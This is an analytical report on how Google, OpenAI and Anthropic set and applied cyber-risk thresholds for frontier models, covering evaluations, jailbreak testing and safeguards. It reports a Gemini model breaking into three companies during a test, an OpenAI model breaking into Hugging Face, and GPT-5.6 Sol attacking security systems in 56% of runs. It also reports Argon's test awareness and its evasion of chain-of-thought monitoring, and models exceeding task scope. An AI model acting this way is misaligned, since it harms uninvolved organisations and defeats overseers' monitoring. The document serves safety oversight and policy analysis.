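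A model at the critical level needs a safety case before any release outside Google. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, its rule was to treat a model as being at a critical level if it couldn't rule this out. If Google applied the same rule to Argon, it needed a safety case even for the first release to defenders. That safety case would have to rely on the vetting of users, the small scale of the release and any monitoring that remained, because this version lacked the cyber guardrails and couldn't be relied on to refuse dangerous cyber requests.

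Google used several layers of protection for the public version. It uses automated classifiers, some of them language models, to detect signs of misuse, and other tools to search for known patterns in text or examine the model's internal activity. It also monitors the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. After release, Google watches for deliberate misuse and can take action against accounts.

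thezvi complains that Google kept the details of these protections vague. But the company did test them. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes cyber sections on how much misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. These are the kinds of evidence a safety case needs.

thezvi also reports that Argon is much more aware than earlier models of when it is being tested, and that it can often get around monitoring of its chain of thought when motivated to do so. This could weaken future verdicts of "not reached", which depend on a model failing tests it is trying to pass. In its chapter on weapons, Google has a separate section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. The cyber chapter has no section with that title, although Google may deal with the problem under another heading.

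Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's "strongest model". It scored 71 per cent on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, compared with 68 per cent for Argon, and 54.8 per cent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell if attackers could exploit a flaw. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google ran these tests without guardrails, so the scores give some idea of what the model can do if someone removes its safeguards.

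Google initially limited Carbon to a subset of cyber defenders and planned to extend access gradually to other trusted partners. Carbon appears stronger than Argon at security work, but Help Net Security's report does not indicate whether Carbon had reached the critical level.

### Three companies entered during a test

In September 2026, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test by the contractor Irregular. Version 3.1 of the framework, which had taken effect a few weeks before the test, has no level for autonomous attacks on weakly defended organisations.

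Unlike results from capture-the-flag challenges, the incident is evidence that a Gemini model can get into systems used by real companies, which nobody had prepared as targets.

But entering a system is only one part of an attack, and the old autonomy level concerned the cost of complete attacks. To judge whether the model met that definition, an assessor would need to know how much people helped it and how well the companies had protected themselves. The assessor would also need to know how many other attempts failed, because three entries in five attempts would be much more alarming than three in 5,000.

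The incident also doesn't show that the model had reached the remaining cyber level, which requires additional expected harm at severe scale. A model could break into many poorly protected systems and still not be able to do severe damage.

The old autonomy level would have helped by requiring Google to publish a separate verdict on attacks against weak targets. Outsiders could then have asked whether the incident changed that verdict. Without that level, the incident doesn't fit easily into the framework. The cyber level covers misuse by attackers, but a contractor running a test isn't an attacker. The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness covers models that could undermine human control, but a model might enter the wrong system without trying to evade anyone.

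Google can still take the incident into account. Version 3.1 of the framework allows alert thresholds to draw on information other than test scores, and Google says it tries to learn from incidents in the areas the framework covers. But neither provision requires Google to publish what it learned or reconsider an earlier verdict.

Whether a model can break into systems is also a separate question from whether it stays within the limits of its task. If testers had failed to seal off the test environment, they would be partly at fault. If the model had ignored clear limits, the problem would be its behaviour, which a level based only on capability wouldn't measure. Google has begun to report figures on such behaviour. Help Net Security writes that Carbon took 26 per cent fewer actions beyond the scope of its tasks, which still leaves about three-quarters of them.

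### One alert for a year of models

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the cyber alert threshold, but Google concluded that none had reached a cyber critical level. The first of these models came out in March 2025 and the last in February 2026.

One explanation is that the safety buffer worked as intended. Google set the alert threshold well below the critical level, so several models could pass it before any came close to that level. Several false alarms would also harm Google much less than one missed warning.

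Evidence from outside Google also suggests that an early warning was reasonable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models' cyber skills were improving quickly across the industry. By its 2025 figures, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. Google's finding on Argon came about 18 months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Argon was close to the critical level, the first alert gave Google a long time to prepare. Google's published safeguards became much more substantial during that time.

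The other explanation is that the alert stopped distinguishing between models. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new Gemini model has reached the critical level. If only a third of the models below that level would set off the alert, news of an alert should raise the estimate to 25 per cent:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓) = 0.25

But once every new flagship model is stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, every one will set off the alert, whether or not it has reached the critical level. The ⅓ becomes 1, so the alert no longer changes the reader's estimate, which stays at 10 per cent.

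Google's response gives some support to this second explanation. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google wrote "we continue to deploy mitigations in this domain" about cyber, and used the same sentence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the model was below the alert threshold. The only difference readers could see was the extra cyber testing, which was worthwhile but doesn't show that the alert led to stronger safeguards.

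Google's forecast from spring 2025 is also inconclusive. Google warned then that a model might reach the critical level within a few months, and no model had officially done so by February 2026. This doesn't show that the warning was wrong, because Google said only that it might happen and had redefined the level in the meantime.

These explanations can both be true. An alert can be useful inside Google, because it makes staff test every new model more closely, while giving outsiders almost no information about how the models differ. The more important disagreement is about how far below the critical level the models were. Suppose Google measured how many stages of its complete attacks each model could finish, and had decided in advance that 80 per cent would count as reaching the level. These invented results would produce the same published verdicts:

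| Invented history | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide buffer | 15% of stages | 30% | 40% |
| Narrow buffer | 55% of stages | 70% | 78% |

In the first history, Google was being cautious and had plenty of time. In the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly at the critical level, which the alert did not show, and slightly better tools could have brought it to that level.

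Google could show which history is more accurate by running the same version of its tests on all of these models, with the same tools and number of attempts. It would need to state beforehand what result would count as reaching the critical level, and then publish how many stages each model completed.

Google would also need to make the same assumptions about attackers for each model. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and to consider attackers ranging from novices to advanced hacking groups. If Google assessed how much one model helps a novice and how much the next helps an expert, the results could differ even if the models were equally capable.

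Google would also need an uplift study of each model, because stage counts don't measure how much time a model saves a human attacker. The case for a wide buffer would be much stronger if Gemini 3.1 Pro saved security specialists only slightly more time than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both fell far short of what a severe attack would need. If the savings grew sharply between models, the repeated alert would have hidden an important change.

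Records of Google's response plans would help show whether the alert had any practical effect. They could list what Google changed after each model, such as new filters, better monitoring or more frequent tests, and any change to the alert threshold.

Comparing the old and new models would be the easiest place to start. Google has already released all of them, so testing them again wouldn't create a new danger or delay a product. It would also let Google measure how much warning its first cyber alert had provided.

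## How OpenAI and Anthropic classified cyber-capable models in the same period

In February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it placed at the alert threshold for cyber but concluded was below the critical level. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" in cyber, a level that requires extra safeguards before release. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

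### A precautionary "High"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its counterpart to Google's framework, has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google's critical level requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

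According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), every severely harmful past attack the company studied required attackers to find advanced exploits, run an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to repeat it or avoid detection. OpenAI tests models' exploit skills with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. It tests whether they can carry out a full attack in simulated networks called the Cyber Range, and it tests their consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications.

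Each test has a pass mark, which OpenAI calls a "canary threshold". A model that misses any of the three is below High, but one that passes them all may still be below it, because the tests are easier than attacks on well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High despite this uncertainty.

Google had a similar rule when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, but left it to experts to decide whether the critical level could be ruled out. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it didn't publish how confident the experts had to be to rule that level out.

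They should have to be quite confident that a model is below the level before deciding against extra safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, including the legitimate work they block, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance of danger is above 5 per cent. An expert who thinks the model is probably below the level, with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, should still want them.

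OpenAI's precaution didn't follow simply from GPT-5.3-Codex being its best hacker. Irregular, the contractor that has also tested Gemini, ran its own challenges on three OpenAI models:

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range (OpenAI) | 47% | 53% | 80% |
| CVE-Bench (OpenAI) | not given | 87% | 90% |
| Network attacks (Irregular) | 100% | 68% | 86% |
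| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories, although OpenAI hadn't treated it as High. Irregular used different software to run the models, which may partly explain the results. OpenAI relied more on its own Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios.

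GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Google had used a similar result, Gemini 3 Pro's 0 out of 13, to support its verdict of "not reached". OpenAI still classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, which Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes as a "conservative deployment posture". Google could reply that GPT-5.3-Codex had succeeded in most of OpenAI's scenarios, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had not completed any full attack.

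### What each classification required

The alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro required only a closer assessment and a response plan. Under OpenAI's framework, High comes with four duties:

- protecting the model's weights to the company's High security standard
- putting safeguards against misuse in place before external release
- guarding against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use
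- contributing to better policies and tools for cyber defence

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague" because it could apply to any dangerous capability.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored its prompts and answers, and tracked suspicious accounts. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* adds that the company sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills.

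OpenAI's published test results show clear gaps in these safeguards. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 78 per cent of risky prompts and 89 per cent of risky answers. About three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and found six. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours.

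OpenAI still judged the risk low enough for release, partly because account monitoring could later catch anyone who got past the safeguards. A High classification therefore doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will stop a skilled attacker. But outsiders could see how often parts of OpenAI's system failed, which Google hadn't let them see for Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI was less cautious about its own use of the model. Its framework appears to require safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal use of a model rated High. In the system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement to apply only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It had no robust test for that ability and relied on proxies. OpenAI treated the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply the full requirement, although it had added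 cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability.

### "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates that conclusion to the night before. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

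OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, after 25 days of further testing. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

These results match the definition much more closely than a count of captured flags does, because nobody had planted the flaws. It's less clear that a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI also used private benchmarks and expert assessments, so its full evidence may be stronger than the examples it described.

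The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused only some of its work. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It had also paused some training for two weeks after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls before restarting a large training run on 28 August. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI had specified the safeguards, and it gave no date for that.

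OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment during training. By then OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Like Google, OpenAI was changing its rules while its models were approaching the capability levels those rules define.

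OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

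The safeguards also cover harmful actions that the model takes on its own. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Google's cyber level covers only misuse by attackers, so a similar result for a Gemini model wouldn't count towards it.

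### Why the labels can't be ranked

It would be easy to arrange Google's alert, OpenAI's High, Google's critical level and OpenAI's Critical on a single ladder. But the decisions differ in several ways at once:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Alert reached, critical level not reached | Treated as High | Critical |
| Definition of severe harm | None given | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Same as for GPT-5.3-Codex |
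| Evidence for the decision | Cyber tests, with no scores published | Passes on three sets of tests | Benchmarks and working attacks on real software |
| Treatment of doubt | Google ruled out the critical level | OpenAI assumed High because it couldn't rule it out | OpenAI tightened controls during the doubt, then confirmed the level |
| Safeguards | Extra testing and continued mitigations | Monitoring, refusals and identity checks | Stronger protections during development and release, with restricted cyber access |

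A model could meet one company's definition but not the other's. A model that can attack reasonably well-protected firms by itself but does only modest damage to each would reach OpenAI's High level. Google would have to decide whether the attacks added up to severe harm. A model that needs constant direction from an expert but helps that expert shut down a national power grid would probably reach Google's critical level. It might not reach High, because the expert's time would still limit the number of attacks.

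The labels also differ in certainty. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, whereas Astra was found to be Critical. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High, but the system card says only that OpenAI was treating it as High.

Test conditions also differ. OpenAI gave models 16 attempts at each Cyber Range scenario, while Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 at each challenge, a difference large enough to affect scores by itself.

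The two February model cards have no shared cyber test for comparing the models. OpenAI compared GPT-5.3-Codex only with its own models, and Google gave no cyber scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The nearest comparison in Google DeepMind's card is the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7 per cent with the same supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 per cent with OpenAI's own software. The choice of software changed which model scored higher, and it could also do so on a cyber test.

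### Anthropic's threshold and the industry consensus

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic's cyber threshold was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's examples, including finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month, so this wording doesn't show how it classified later models.

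Anthropic's definition covers both uplift and autonomy. Its examples give testers specific abilities to look for, whereas Google has to estimate how much harm those abilities would add. But "significantly" leaves a lot of room for judgment, and the definition doesn't specify what Anthropic should do if it can't tell whether a model qualifies.

The Forum's list of member companies' thresholds includes those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's February 2026 paper describes an emerging consensus on two dangers: models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out complete attacks on their own. Google had removed its separate level for autonomous attacks five months earlier. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as an important marker, but Google's definition doesn't mention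 it.

The Forum classifies Google's level as a capability threshold, but it is much like the Forum's risk thresholds, which measure the likelihood or severity of harm. The Forum considers risk thresholds more direct but harder to apply reliably, because future harm is so uncertain. Google's change from attack costs to expected harm involved the same trade-off.

Members agree that companies should base their decisions on several tests and other evidence, since one result will rarely be enough. They haven't agreed on which combination is sufficient, or on what counts as "significant" uplift. Google and OpenAI therefore couldn't have used the consensus to decide what to do with a model that passed some tests and failed others. The companies also reached it through discussions among themselves, so it is better evidence of what they find workable than of what would be safe.

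The Forum is clearer about the benefits to defenders. Companies already use AI to search widely used software for unknown flaws, and the Forum expects developers to weigh such benefits against the risk of misuse. One way to do this is to give vetted defenders more access than the public, as OpenAI did with Astra and Google with Gemini 4 Argon.

Applicants can fake credentials to pass vetting, and small organisations may lack the staff to meet the requirements, even though they often have the weakest defences. The Forum also says that companies shouldn't decide alone how to balance risks and benefits, and calls for input from security experts and policymakers. Google DeepMind cites automated defence as a reason not to require stricter protection of a model's weights, but it doesn't list benefits to defenders among the factors for judging whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.
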